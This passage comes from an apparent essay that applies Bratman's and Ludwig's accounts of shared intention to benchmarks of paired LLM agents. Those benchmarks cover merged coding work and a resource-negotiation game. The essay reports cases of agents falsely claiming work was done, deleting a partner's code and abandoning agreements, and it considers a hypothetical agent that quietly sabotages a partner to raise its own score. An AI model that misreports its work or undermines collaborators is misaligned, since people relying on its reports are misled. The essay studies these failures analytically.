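| Agreed interfaces | How one part calls another | B names the option "descending", but another agent's code calls it "reverse" and crashes |
| Agreed meaning | What values stand for and how parts behave | A changes the order of the words, but another agent's code relies on the old order |

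The last failure is the hardest to notice because the agents never edit the same line and the sorting function still takes and returns a list of words. Suppose agent C, working in a separate file, writes a search that halves the sorted list at each step and relies on capital letters coming first. After A's edit, the list reads "apple, banana, Cherry". A search for "Cherry" starts at the middle word, "banana", then moves to the first half of the list, where a capitalised word would have been under the old order, and reports that "Cherry" is missing.

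Because J here is a working program, the agents' plans mesh only if the resulting code works together. Overlap between edits is a much poorer guide. A's and B's edits conflicted although one edit could serve both, while A's and C's did not conflict although their code fails when combined. Counting merge conflicts can therefore understate or overstate how well a team is coordinated. Tests of the combined program come closer to measuring mesh, but they have to cover each feature and the behaviour that each part relies on in the others.

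### Bringing plans into mesh

Partial plans can clash at first, because each agent may settle a detail before it knows what its partner has chosen. Bratman's condition allows this, since it requires only that the agents intend their subplans to mesh. If A and B discover their clash at noon and agree on the joint edit an hour later, they have done what he would expect. An agent violates the condition if it is content to leave a known clash unresolved, or if it plans to get its own way by bypassing its partner.

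An agent that intends its subplans to mesh with its partner's will tend to look at the partner's plans before committing to anything that affects both. When it finds a clash, it will look for a way to carry out both plans, or give up a detail that matters little to it. Once the agents have settled the point, it will reject options that would bring the clash back. It also has to act in time, since a compromise is no use after the team has delivered the program.

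An agent that insists on its own version when it would lose nothing by compromising gives clearer evidence that it does not intend mesh than an agent that resists a laborious rewrite. *Cooperation*, a paper on whether shared intentions require cooperation, considers a similar refusal, in which someone deliberately buys a paint colour that her partner said he did not want, although he knew other colours were available at a similar price. The case might tempt us to think that joint action from a shared intention always requires cooperation, but the paper goes on to dispute this. The detail about price is still useful for a test, because it shows that she could have compromised without spending much more.

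Resolving a conflict is weak evidence of a shared intention if the harness blocks delivery until the conflict is gone. An agent that cares only about its own feature would also have to resolve it, and might do so by deleting its partner's lines. It would be stronger evidence if agent A kept the option for descending order when nobody was going to check for it.

### Ludwig's objection

In Bratman's 2014 book, the participants intend their subplans to mesh all the way down, that is, in every detail. Ludwig counts the appeal to meshing subplans among the account's central insights. But he argues that Bratman has described a special kind of joint activity, and that complete mesh is not part of shared intention in general. He compares this to explaining what makes someone a good person by describing what it takes to go beyond the call of duty. Ludwig grants that such a demanding condition may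 still serve Bratman's strategy of sufficiency. But mismatches like Sue and Jake's can arise almost anywhere, so he doubts that the account would cover much of the joint activity it was meant to explain.

Ludwig argues that only subplans made for the sake of J have to mesh, so competitive games are not counterexamples. Two chess players intend to play together although each plans to beat the other, but he does not count a plan to win as a subplan for playing chess. The same reasoning applies to a team in which one agent writes a program and another tries to break it. The tester succeeds only when the writer's code fails, but their subplans for delivering a sound program can still mesh.

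It is harder to say how much mesh is enough. Ludwig thinks it would be too strict to require that the participants intend their subplans to mesh and have none meant to subvert each other's contributions to J, because of cases like sibling rivalry. A brother might secretly spoil some of his sister's work on a joint project so that she doesn't outshine him, but never enough to stop the project from succeeding. Ludwig thinks they still carry out the project together intentionally.

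Requiring only that some subplans mesh would be too lax. Ludwig imagines two gangsters from rival families who each have orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each plans to lure the other to the same deserted lot and put him in the trunk of his car, and this is common knowledge. Their subplans mesh until they reach the lot, but they do not share an intention to go to New York together. Ludwig tentatively suggests that participants must intend to have the same understanding of their roles, at least when they act, within some margin of error.

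If Ludwig is right, a test that fails an agent team for every mismatch is too strict, and would also fail many human teams. An uneven split of the work or a duplicated helper function need not count against the agents. But if one agent deletes its partner's feature while combining their edits, that should count heavily against them, even after an hour of well-matched planning, because they differ about their roles at the time they act.

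The more mismatch a test allows between subplans, the more easily a team can pass by luck or because an orchestrator divided the work well. So experimenters should decide before a run which parts of the agents' plans have to fit together, such as who does what and how the finished components must behave.

Even with a fixed margin, sabotage is hard to classify. Suppose an agent quietly weakens its partner's contributions to improve its own score, but never enough to endanger the program. That agent does not intend for their subplans to mesh at every level, so the team fails Bratman's conditions. On Ludwig's view, the two agents might still share an intention to deliver the program.

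## Whether coding agents' plans mesh

An experimenter can decide which parts of two agents' plans must fit together, then write tests of the combined program to check that they do. Two benchmarks do this for pairs of coding agents. In both, each agent has its own job on the same program, and the pair succeeds only if the combined code does both jobs.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task contains two features, meaning additions or repairs to the library, and each agent receives the description of only one. The features are small, and the correct code for one changes about 52 lines on average. Each agent works in a separate copy of the library and can't see its partner's edits. It can send a message at any time, and the message appears automatically in the partner's next prompt. When both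 agents have finished, software merges their edits and runs the tests for both features.

For each group of features, the researchers also wrote code that implements all of them and passes every test. The two features assigned in a task are therefore compatible, although the researchers' own separate solutions to them conflict in 77 per cent of the tasks.

The instructions gave both agents a common end, which was a clean merge. Each agent read that another agent was implementing a different feature on a separate branch, that the test would merge both branches, and that "You must prevent any merge conflicts." The instructions did not describe the partner's feature or ask the agent to make sure that it worked. An agent could have inferred that both features mattered, and the benchmark's rules allowed a pair to divide the two features differently. Still, a clean merge that breaks the partner's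 feature is weaker evidence against shared intention than a merge conflict, because only the conflict goes against an end that the instructions explicitly gave both agents.

### Two agents against one

For the solo baseline, one agent received both features. The table shows the share of the 652 tasks that each model completed.

| Model | One agent with both features | Two agents with one feature each |
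|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time in pairs, roughly half the solo rate. Across all five models, pairs completed 558 tasks and solo agents 1,039, a loss of 46 per cent. Elsewhere they put the average loss at 30 per cent and, after averaging over levels of difficulty, at 41 per cent. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

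They contrast this loss with human teams, which usually get more done with more members, but they tested no human pairs on these tasks. The solo agent also reads both descriptions before it starts, an advantage that has little to do with teamwork. Two people who had each read only one description would be at the same disadvantage as the paired agents.

In a small experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some of this fall would occur even without coordination problems if each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass. If every feature passed or failed independently, at the rate implied by the two-agent result, about 57 per cent of three-agent teams and 47 per cent of four-agent teams would succeed. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that the larger teams also coordinated less well,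 although the 46 tasks came from only three groups of features.

### What messages changed

Khatua and colleagues repeated the runs without the messaging tool. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but it did not significantly raise any model's success rate. The agents did use the tool, spending up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

How the researchers combined the code helps explain this. They first tried ordinary merging software. If the result didn't pass the tests, they kept both agents' versions of the conflicting lines, and if that failed too, they used a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. With ordinary merging alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12.3 to 16.7 per cent. After the repairs, GPT-5 succeeded 27.9 per cent of the time with or without messages,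 while Claude succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time without them and 25.9 per cent with them. So messages helped these pairs write code that worked after an ordinary merge, but the repairs fixed many of the same problems for pairs that had never communicated. Messages would help more in a project without such repairs.

Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs that had a plan in the first turn and in 51.5 per cent of the others. The difference was significant at seven of eight levels of difficulty. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 in pairs that had conflicts. Khatua and colleagues interpret questions as a sign of trouble rather than a remedy for it. But the study did not randomly assign agents to open with a plan, and a pair that plans at once may also work more carefully afterwards.

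### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing on who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). These correspond to the shallowest and deepest of the three levels of fit.

The main example comes from Jinja, a Python template engine. One of its functions groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities, off by default. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines, where the function lists its inputs. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about files and line numbers. Agent 2 said it would wait for Agent 1 to finish, although Agent 1's edits would never appear in Agent 2's copy. Agent 2 then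 added both options to its version to avoid a conflict, but it reported the wrong default for Agent 1's option, and the pair failed the task.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents negotiated where to edit but never what to build, and that one message about the default would have prevented the failure. But they also report that Agent 1 had mentioned that its default should match the library's sorting function, which ignores case, and that Agent 2 neither confirmed this nor acted on it. The problem was more that Agent 2 didn't use what Agent 1 said than that the agents didn't mention the default.

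Agent 2 was trying to make the plans mesh, since it copied its partner's option so that the merge would go through. In another run, an agent was writing a new data type and warned its partner that there would be a conflict if they both added it. The partner announced that it would add the type anyway, as part of a complete section, and got the pattern wrong. The merged code kept the partner's version, and the tests failed. The partner apparently wanted a clean merge, but it tried to get one by doing the other agent's job despite the warning.

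The instructions may have produced much of this pattern. Khatua and colleagues told agents to give exact file paths and line numbers, to divide shared files into sections that did not overlap, and to coordinate line by line. The instructions did not mention agreeing on default values or behaviour. Khatua and colleagues arrived at this wording by correcting earlier failures, including those of agents that began work before coordinating. The runs therefore show that agents will try to mesh their plans at the level their instructions specify, often with some success. They do not show whether the same agents would have neglected behaviour if told to agree on it.

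### Why pairs failed

To find out why coordination broke down, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes by hand:

- Expectation (42 per cent): one agent clearly says what it is doing, but its partner proceeds as if it were not doing it.
- Commitment (32 per cent): an agent does not do what it promised.
- Communication (26 per cent): the agents do not convey their plans or leave questions unanswered. In one run an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got a reply.

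Expectation failures come closest to a failure to intend that the plans mesh, because the agent knows its partner's plan and does not adjust to it. But the agent might want the plans to mesh and be unable to work out how edits it can't see will affect its own code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training plays a part. Developers train models to look for evidence and distrust claims they cannot check, while an agent in a separate workspace has to take its partner's word. They did not test this hypothesis.

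A broken commitment is also ambiguous, because the agent may have dropped its intention or may have believed that it had carried it out. One agent promised to add two settings to a function and then reported that it had added both, but the merged code contained only one. A false report like this looks more like carelessness than a change of plan, but it does similar damage because the partner relies on it.

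These percentages are rough because the researchers read only 50 of the about 2,700 paired runs that the five models failed. Even if those 50 were a random sample, expectation failures could plausibly make up anywhere from 29 to 56 per cent of all failures, and communication failures 16 to 40 per cent, so the ranking of the causes is uncertain. The paper also reports no check on whether a second reader would have assigned the same causes.

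For the larger set, GPT-5 labelled every failed run by its visible symptoms, such as duplicated work or unanswered questions. Human experts independently labelled 50 runs and agreed with it on 48. This is good evidence that GPT-5 applied the definitions as the experts did, but it does not show that the symptoms caused the failures. GPT-5 labelled only failed runs, so its labels don't show how often successful pairs also repeated themselves or ignored questions. The rules also required evidence from the conversation before GPT-5 could call something a coordination failure, so it may have missed pairs that failed over something neither agent mentioned. Semantic mismatches are likely to arise in those cases.

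A model judge also counted communication errors. The printed instructions for that count give uncorrected false claims and repeated messages the same code. If the judge received the instructions in that form, it could easily have mixed up the two.

### Divisions that both agents confirmed

In some successful runs, the agents agreed on who would handle which part of the task, and both explicitly acknowledged the split. Khatua and colleagues think these divisions worked because both agents acknowledged them, since an agent can easily miss or misunderstand its partner's announcement. Other successful pairs reserved exact blocks of lines for each agent. In others, one agent proposed alternative plans, each specifying everything both agents would do, and its partner chose one.

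Agents were instructed to divide files into reserved blocks of lines, so Khatua and colleagues are not quite right to say that nobody prompted these behaviours. But agents were not instructed to confirm a division or to offer a partner a choice, which makes these acts better evidence that the agents themselves were trying to make their plans mesh.

Confirming a division of work also helps make the plan common knowledge, so each agent can leave its partner's part alone for a reason they share. Khatua and colleagues describe these patterns as rare and largely absent from failed runs, but they give no counts, so we cannot tell how much more often pairs succeeded after confirming a division.

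### Newer models

All five models in those runs date from 2025. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, later tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. One agent completed 26, and two agents using the benchmark's official arrangement completed 13, so the newer model kept no more of its solo performance in a pair than the older models did. Two agents in a harness called Relic, which turns rules learned from earlier teamwork into checks on later work, completed 28. Two more tasks than the solo agent is too small a lead to show that the pair was better, but the harness seems to have removed the loss caused by pairing.

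Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. Relic completed 371 of the remaining 469, compared with 277 for an earlier system of peers. If no agent could pass the broken tasks, the original percentages are too low for both pairs and solo agents, but the ratio between them is unaffected. Other developers want to prevent collisions. *Claim Plane* (2026), for example, describes software that checks whether the edits agents have declared are compatible, but its main test on these tasks was only planned.

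Dividing the work does not always lower performance. *TeamBench* (2026) uses different tasks and gives each agent in a team a separate role. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 37.8 per cent of these tasks with a team and 35.6 per cent alone. Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate was 16.7 points higher with a team, while GPT-5.4 Mini's was 4.4 points lower. Models with low solo scores often gained the most.

### Agents working for different people

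Programmers who share a codebase often have different goals. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, using a benchmark called ParallACT. Each of its 155 tasks gives two agents separate requirements, as if two developers had made requests without consulting each other.

In the 70 complementary tasks, the agents' code has to work together, and neither part passes the test alone. In one task, the agents work on Vuls, a program that looks for known security flaws in devices. Agent A has to make it recognize a certain family of network switches, and agent B has to choose the right software labels once the program has recognized the device.

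In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requirements change the same code, and their reference solutions can't simply be merged. Despite the name, a joint solution always exists. Mediratta and colleagues illustrate the idea with the two requests from the sorting example above. A real example is a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a name is valid. Agent A has to impose stricter rules on names, and Agent B has to add an option that accepts several names joined by dots. The joint solution splits the text at the dots and applies A's stricter rules to each part. But agents that work apart tend to produce one function that has the stricter rules but lacks the option, and another that has the option but keeps the old rules.

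The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. They ran three open-weight models, each in two harnesses, on all 155 tasks. A parallel pair passed if any of three ways of merging its edits produced code that met both requirements. The table gives the results for Opus 4.8.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% |
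| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Aware of each other, without messages | 26% | 60% |
| Free messaging through a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| Messaging at set points through a shared file | 22% | 71% |
| Free messaging through separate inboxes | 30% | 69% |
| Messaging at set points through separate inboxes | 32% | 77% |
| Messaging, with both requirements and a common end | 56% | 83% |
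| Agent B starts after agent A finishes | 54% | 77% |
| Agents take two turns each | 50% | 80% |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 77% |

The gap between one agent and two remained even when each agent's own code worked, so poor programming does not explain it. In another version of the experiment, each parallel agent could run the tests for its own requirement while it worked. Each agent's code passed its own tests in 98 per cent of the contradictory tasks, but the combined code passed in only 38 per cent. A single agent with both requirements and all the tests passed in 98 per cent. The open-weight models showed a similar gap, with pairs passing in 32 per cent and single agents in 96 per cent.

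Pairs of agents failed differently on the two kinds of task. In 58 per cent of the failed parallel runs on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination passed both sets. Nearly all of these runs had overlapping edits. In 53 per cent of the failures on complementary tasks, the code merged without a conflict, but the agents had not agreed on an interface, so the two halves did not match in a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data.

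### Knowing about a partner

The unaware agents had no shared goal and no partner to consider, so their failures show only that plans made separately often clash. The aware agents learned that another agent was working in the same repository on "a related requirement", but each received only its own requirement and no instruction to make the other one succeed.

This awareness changed little. Success on contradictory tasks rose from 8 to 13 out of 50, which could easily be chance, and the open-weight models' average stayed at 19 per cent. On complementary tasks, those models improved from 53 to 58 per cent. Knowing about a partner seemed to matter in the Vuls example. When agent B was unaware of agent A, it wrote its own code for recognizing the switches, which clashed with A's. Their combined code passed when they knew of each other. One agent may have left the job to the other, but this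 is a single case.

Messaging produced modest gains. The best arrangement for Opus 4.8 gave agents separate inboxes and fixed points at which to share their plans and check for replies. These agents succeeded on 32 per cent of contradictory tasks, compared with 16 per cent for unaware agents. The difference only just reaches statistical significance, and it is one of 18 comparisons that Mediratta and colleagues made for these tasks. The agents' token use, a measure of how much text the model processed, was 2.2 times that of a single agent given both requirements. Open-weight models succeeded on 24 to 27 per cent of contradictory tasks when agents exchanged messages through a shared file.

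The agents made some effort to fit their plans together. In about four-fifths of turns on contradictory tasks, they sent their first message before editing anything. In 88 per cent of conversations on these tasks, they discussed the code that both had to change, and in 59 per cent they reached a concrete agreement on names, data or who would edit what. For complementary tasks, the figures were 76 and 74 per cent. The agents reached agreement more often when their instructions included set points for checking in, which suggests that some of the effort came from the instructions.

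Yet agents read only about two-thirds of the messages, and only 21 to 23 per cent before making their first edit. Over a quarter of the messages arrived after the recipient had finished. Mediratta and colleagues liken this to the unanswered questions in CooperBench, but the harnesses differ. A CooperBench agent receives new messages automatically, whereas a ParallACT agent has to run a command to read them, which agents mostly did at the beginning and end of their work. Some of the late reading may therefore result from how messages are delivered.

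Even when agents on contradictory tasks reached a concrete agreement, 61 per cent of the runs ended in a merge conflict, and only 19 per cent of those passed. Some pairs agreed on a correct joint design, but both agents then wrote it, with different variable names or punctuation. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to its partner, so nobody did it. These agents often tried to keep their agreement, so a conflict doesn't show that either had abandoned it. They had agreed on what to build but not on who would write it, the reverse of the pattern in the Jinja case.

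A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, produced the figures on what agents discussed and agreed. As a useful precaution, it was not told whether a run had passed. It matched one researcher's labels on 27 of 30 conversations. Corrected for chance agreement, the score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, so differences of a few points in these figures mean little. The figures on when agents read messages came from the logs.

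### Adding a common end

In one arrangement, each agent also received its partner's requirement, with instructions that "both requirements must hold after the merge" and that the agents should solve them jointly. This is the only parallel arrangement in ParallACT that clearly passes the common-end check. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 56 per cent of contradictory tasks in this arrangement, compared with 32 per cent in the best ordinary messaging arrangement and 62 per cent for a single agent. The open-weight models improved from 28 to 48 per cent.

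In all 48 of the conversations on contradictory tasks that Mediratta and colleagues analysed, the agents reached a concrete agreement, and in 85 per cent they decided who would own the disputed code. Merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an agreed owner passed 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the rest.

Each agent's own code showed a similar pattern when tested alone. Among unaware pairs, agent B's code passed B's tests in 92 per cent of contradictory tasks. With a common end, it passed in only 70 per cent, and agent A's rate fell from 68 to 56 per cent, although the combined code did much better. The rates would fall this way if the agents had left some of their own requirements to each other. In 15 per cent of runs, one agent did everything and its partner withdrew. These runs avoid a clash without requiring two pieces of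 code to fit, so they provide little evidence about whether agents can make detailed subplans mesh.

When the agents improved, they had gained a common end, exact knowledge of what their partners needed, and a new command that let them wait up to 90 seconds for a message. Mediratta and colleagues present this arrangement as a test of whether missing information about the partner's task explains the earlier failures. Since all of these things changed at once, the test can't show how much the information or the common end contributed.

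### Taking turns and delegating

Agents could also avoid clashes by working one after the other. When agent B started from agent A's finished code, Opus 4.8 passed 54 per cent of contradictory tasks, compared with 16 per cent for unaware agents working at the same time. Both approaches used almost the same number of tokens. Open-weight models rose from 19 to 60 per cent, matching their single-agent results. Giving each agent a second turn used more tokens without significantly improving Opus 4.8's results.

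These pairs did about as well as the pairs with a common end, although each agent again had only its own requirement. Agent B could read A's code and fit its changes around it without caring whether A's requirement succeeded. Turn-taking can thus make plans mesh even when there is little reason to think that either agent intends it. In the Ansible example, the Opus 4.8 agents passed every time they took turns and failed every time they worked in parallel, even when they had a common end.

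Mediratta and colleagues count a handoff as an overwrite if the second agent removes at least half of the lines that the first agent has just added. Overwrites occurred in 23 per cent of handoffs on contradictory tasks and 5 per cent on complementary ones. The first agent's requirement passed in 37 per cent of runs with an overwrite and 73 per cent of runs without one.

When agents could see who had changed what, they overwrote each other's work in 30 per cent of handoffs, compared with 15 per cent without the edit history. Mediratta and colleagues had expected the history to help agents preserve more of each other's work. Without it, agents sometimes treated their predecessor's edits as part of the existing program and built on them. The transcripts suggest that agents with the history compared those edits with their own requirement and took them for a failed attempt to meet it. The instructions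 invited this mistake, because they mentioned that another agent had already worked on the program but not that it had been serving someone else's request. An agent that deletes a partner's work for this reason has misunderstood the work, but has not necessarily put its own goal first.

Finally, an orchestrator received both requirements and had to assign one to each of two subagents, without writing any code itself. Opus 4.8 passed 58 per cent of contradictory tasks and 77 per cent of complementary ones this way, not significantly below its results as a single agent. Delegation reduced the open-weight models' success from 60 to 46 per cent on contradictory tasks and from 72 to 59 per cent on complementary ones. The orchestrator chose what to tell each subagent and could run them one after the other, so any fit between their code may have been due to the orchestrator.

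## Mutual responsiveness in intention: revising plans in the light of a partner's

Coding agents that take turns can fit their code together even though only the second adjusts to the first. Bratman's condition of mutual responsiveness in intention is more demanding. It requires each agent to adjust its plans to the other's in order to carry out the joint activity J, so both must still have plans they can change.

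Suppose Ann and Ben are painting a house together. Ann plans to paint the front door on Saturday, but Ben has hired a sander for the wall beside it that day, and the dust would stick to wet paint. To respond to Ben's plan, Ann has to learn about the sander, realise what the dust would do, move the door to Sunday, tell Ben, and leave the door alone on Saturday. An AI agent in her place could fail at any of these steps, as Ann could.

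| Step | How Ann could fail | How an AI agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the partner's plan | She never asks what Ben is doing on Saturday | It does not ask, or does not read the reply |
| See its bearing on J | She hears about the sander but doesn't think of the dust | It can repeat the partner's plan but misses the clash |
| Revise its own plan | She sees the problem and keeps to Saturday | It stays with its first proposal |
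| Make the revision known | She moves the door to Sunday without telling Ben | It changes its plan only in its private notes |
| Let the revision govern action | She agrees to Sunday, then paints on Saturday anyway | It agrees to one division of the work and acts on another |

A log shows whether a message arrived but may not show why the recipient failed to use it. In the Jinja case, Agent 2 read its partner's remark about the default setting and still got the default wrong. It may have misunderstood the remark, or understood it and later lost track of it.

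The log also gives little evidence of the agent's purpose. Someone haggling over a car learns what the seller wants, revises an offer and keeps to the deal, but does so to pay less. Responsiveness is evidence of shared intention only if the agent adjusts its plans for the sake of J. The common-end check therefore matters a great deal here, because most of the evidence comes from negotiations in which each agent has its own end.

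### A negotiation over shared resources

In May 2026, researchers at Stanford University reported results from a negotiation game for two agents. Each agent has three private projects, which use fixed amounts of one or more resources and earn a reward each time the agent runs them. The resource names vary, but in one version a shop stocks 10 wood at $1, 10 stone at $1.50 and 6 gold at $3. Each agent can spend $18 a round on at most two kinds of resource.

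The agents first exchange messages, up to five each. Each then places an order without seeing the other's. If between them they order more of any item than the shop has, the round is void and neither earns a reward. Nothing carries over to the next round except what the agents remember.

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) played 720 games of four rounds each, for a total of 2,880 rounds. In some games a model played with a copy of itself, and in others it played with a different model. In some games the projects changed every round. In some, the researchers also cleared an agent's memory of its partner after each round and told it that it was facing a new opponent.

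The instructions gave each agent the goal to "maximize your cumulative reward across all rounds". The game therefore fails the common-end check, although the agents have private reasons to understand each other's plans, since both lose the round if they clash.

The researchers varied how far the agents' interests conflicted. Their compatibility ratio divides the most that a pair could earn together by what the two could earn if each had the shop to itself:

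ratio = best joint reward ÷ (A's best reward alone + B's best reward alone)

In one scenario, agent A's best project turns 3 stone into a reward of 9, and agent B's turns 3 stone and 1 wood into 9. Alone in the shop, each could run its best project three times and earn 27, for a total of 54. But the two plans together need 18 stone, and the shop has 10. The best they can do together is for one to use 9 stone and earn 27 while the other earns 2 from a poorer project. The ratio of their best joint reward to the total they could earn alone is 29 ÷ 54, or about 0.54.

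Suppose instead that A and B split the stone equally, so that A earns 9 and B earns 13 each round. Over two rounds, A would earn 18 and B 26, but each would earn 29 if they took turns having most of the stone. Taking turns is better for both, even if neither cares about the other's reward. Agents rarely did this in games with fixed projects, where the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3 per cent of the time and full alternation over four rounds occurred 2.2 per cent of the time. These averages include games in which the agents' interests hardly conflicted and there was less reason to alternate.

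A ratio of 1 means that both agents can get their best result in the same round, but they may still have to coordinate. In one such scenario, A can earn its maximum of 10 with 6 wood and 1 gold. B can earn its maximum of 10 with either 3 stone and 3 gold or 6 wood and 4 gold. If B chooses the second option, the two orders total 12 wood and both agents earn nothing.

### What talking achieved

One agent planning alone with both agents' information could find the best allocation, so these models could do the arithmetic. Pairs, however, needed to talk. The table shows the share of the best joint reward that pairs of the same model earned when they kept the same partner throughout.

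| Model | Ratio about 0.5: talk / no talk | Ratio about 0.8: talk / no talk | Ratio about 1: talk / no talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 72% / 22% | 88% / 29% | 96% / 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% / 12% | 76% / 31% | 92% / 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65% / 17% | 69% / 24% | 75% / 63% |

Among pairs without messages, most of the loss came from void rounds. At the lowest ratio, these pairs ordered too much in 72 to 81 per cent of rounds, depending on the model, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for pairs with messages.

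Agents clearly used what they heard, but they often settled on a plan before they had heard much. In 12.9 per cent of rounds, one agent proposed what the other should take, typically in its first message, when neither knew the other's needs. In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20.4 per cent of these proposals exactly. About two in five of those led to a worse joint result than the pair could have achieved. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44 per cent of proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 21 per cent. An agent that accepts a proposal at once has adjusted to its partner's plan without working out what the plan means for either of them.

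Agents also used equal splits as a shortcut. Both agents asked for the same amount of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of these rounds fell short of the best joint result. In one game with changing partners, one agent asked for 6 stone and left its partner 4. The partner also wanted 6, which would let it run a project twice for a reward of 18. They settled on 5 each without comparing what each split would earn.

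After a void round, agents repeated their orders only 0.6 per cent of the time. After any round that fell short of the joint optimum, pairs changed their allocation 84.3 per cent of the time, which the researchers call the "lose-shift" rate. This rate alone doesn't show responsiveness, because an agent could ignore its partner's plan and simply change its order whenever the reward disappoints. Agents were less flexible after success. When a round went through but left joint reward unclaimed, pairs repeated exactly the same allocation 29.2 per cent of the time, which the researchers call "stubborn anchoring". This may not be a mistake for an agent with a private end, because the allocation that wastes joint reward may suit that agent well.

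A better sign of responsiveness is that an agent notices a misunderstanding, asks or explains, and the pair changes its plan as a result. In one game, agent B proposed a division based on a wrong idea of what A's project needed. A corrected the mistake and suggested a different division, which B accepted. Both kept to it and reached the best joint result. A model judge found such repairs in 23.8 per cent of all rounds, but this figure is probably too high, because in a sample of 40 rounds that people also labelled, the judge found repairs in 40 per cent and the human raters in 15 per cent.

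The agents did not depend on having a partner like themselves. At the lowest compatibility ratio, even the weakest mixed pair, GPT-5 Mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash, earned 74 per cent of the best joint reward. Pairs of the same model earned between 57 and 69 per cent, averaged over games with a fixed partner and games with changing partners. This is surprising because two copies of one model should find it easier to predict each other, but they may also be more likely to reach for the same resource.

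### When nothing about the task is hidden

To find out how much of the trouble came from missing information, the researchers showed the agents each other's projects before they began to talk. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 120 games (480 rounds) this way. The table compares these games with those the same pair played under the ordinary rules.

| Measure | Ordinary rules | Projects visible to both |
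|---|---|---|
| Agents had conflicting models of the task | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| An agent abandoned an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Void rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Equal splits that wasted joint reward | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Share of best joint reward earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Allocation repeated although it wasted joint reward | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Knowing each other's projects reduced disagreement about the task from 180 of 480 rounds to 5 (first row), but reduced the number of rounds in which agents broke their word only from 71 to 66 (second row). An agent can therefore learn what its partner needs, agree on a plan that respects it, and still act on a different plan.

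The project names may explain part of the first result. Both agents had a "project_a", a "project_b" and a "project_c", but each agent's projects had different requirements from its partner's. The instructions said that the other party had its own projects, but some agents thought their partner was describing their projects incorrectly. One asked its partner to confirm which set of rules it was using. Showing the agents both lists would clear up this confusion without making them better at understanding a partner in general.

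The failure to reach the best joint result more often is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neither agent was instructed to maximise the joint reward. The agents may also have had incomplete information, since the researchers describe a smaller trial of 12 games as additionally exposing each agent's reward function. Pairs in that trial reached the best joint result in 64.6 per cent of rounds, the highest rate in the study, but the figure is uncertain because the trial had only 48 rounds.

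Model judges assigned the labels in the first two rows after reading the conversations, the orders and the results. On the 40 rounds that people also labelled, agreement corrected for chance was modest, at 0.53 for conflicting models of the task and 0.63 for abandoned agreements, where 1 is perfect. Labelling errors alone probably do not explain the difference between 37.5 and 1.0 per cent, but a difference of one percentage point in abandoned agreements is not meaningful.

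Prompts that targeted a single step had mixed results. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash to begin each round by sharing their projects, in 20 games at the lowest ratio, the share of void rounds fell from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent. When they instead told the agents to reason about each other's goals, the share of rounds with the best joint result fell from 20.7 to 16.3 per cent. The researchers call this drop a collapse, but it amounts to three or four rounds in 80.

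### Bratman's theory in three stages

*When Plans Collide*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, applies Bratman's theory to what appears to be the same game. It divides joint planning into three stages:

- Mutual responsiveness: agents acquire the information about their partner that they need for planning.
- Joint plan formation: they negotiate and commit to one shared plan instead of two parallel ones.
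- Subplan execution: what each agent does fits the joint plan up to the moment of decision.

The paper reports a typical failure at each stage. Agents disclose too little, anchor on uninformed proposals without really planning together, and abandon plans they have agreed to in words. This division lets a designer treat each failure separately. The experiment with visible projects supports this division, since the information removed one kind of failure but not another.

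As an account of Bratman, though, the first stage requires too little. For him, mutually responsive agents must adjust their plans to what they learn about each other, not merely learn it, and the paper places that adjustment in the second stage. An agent that asks about its partner's projects in order to grab what the partner needs would easily pass the first stage. If this is the Stanford game, the phrase "joint plan" could also mislead, because two agents that each want the highest private reward can agree on an allocation, as a buyer and a seller agree on a price, without intending anything together.

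### Why agents abandon agreements

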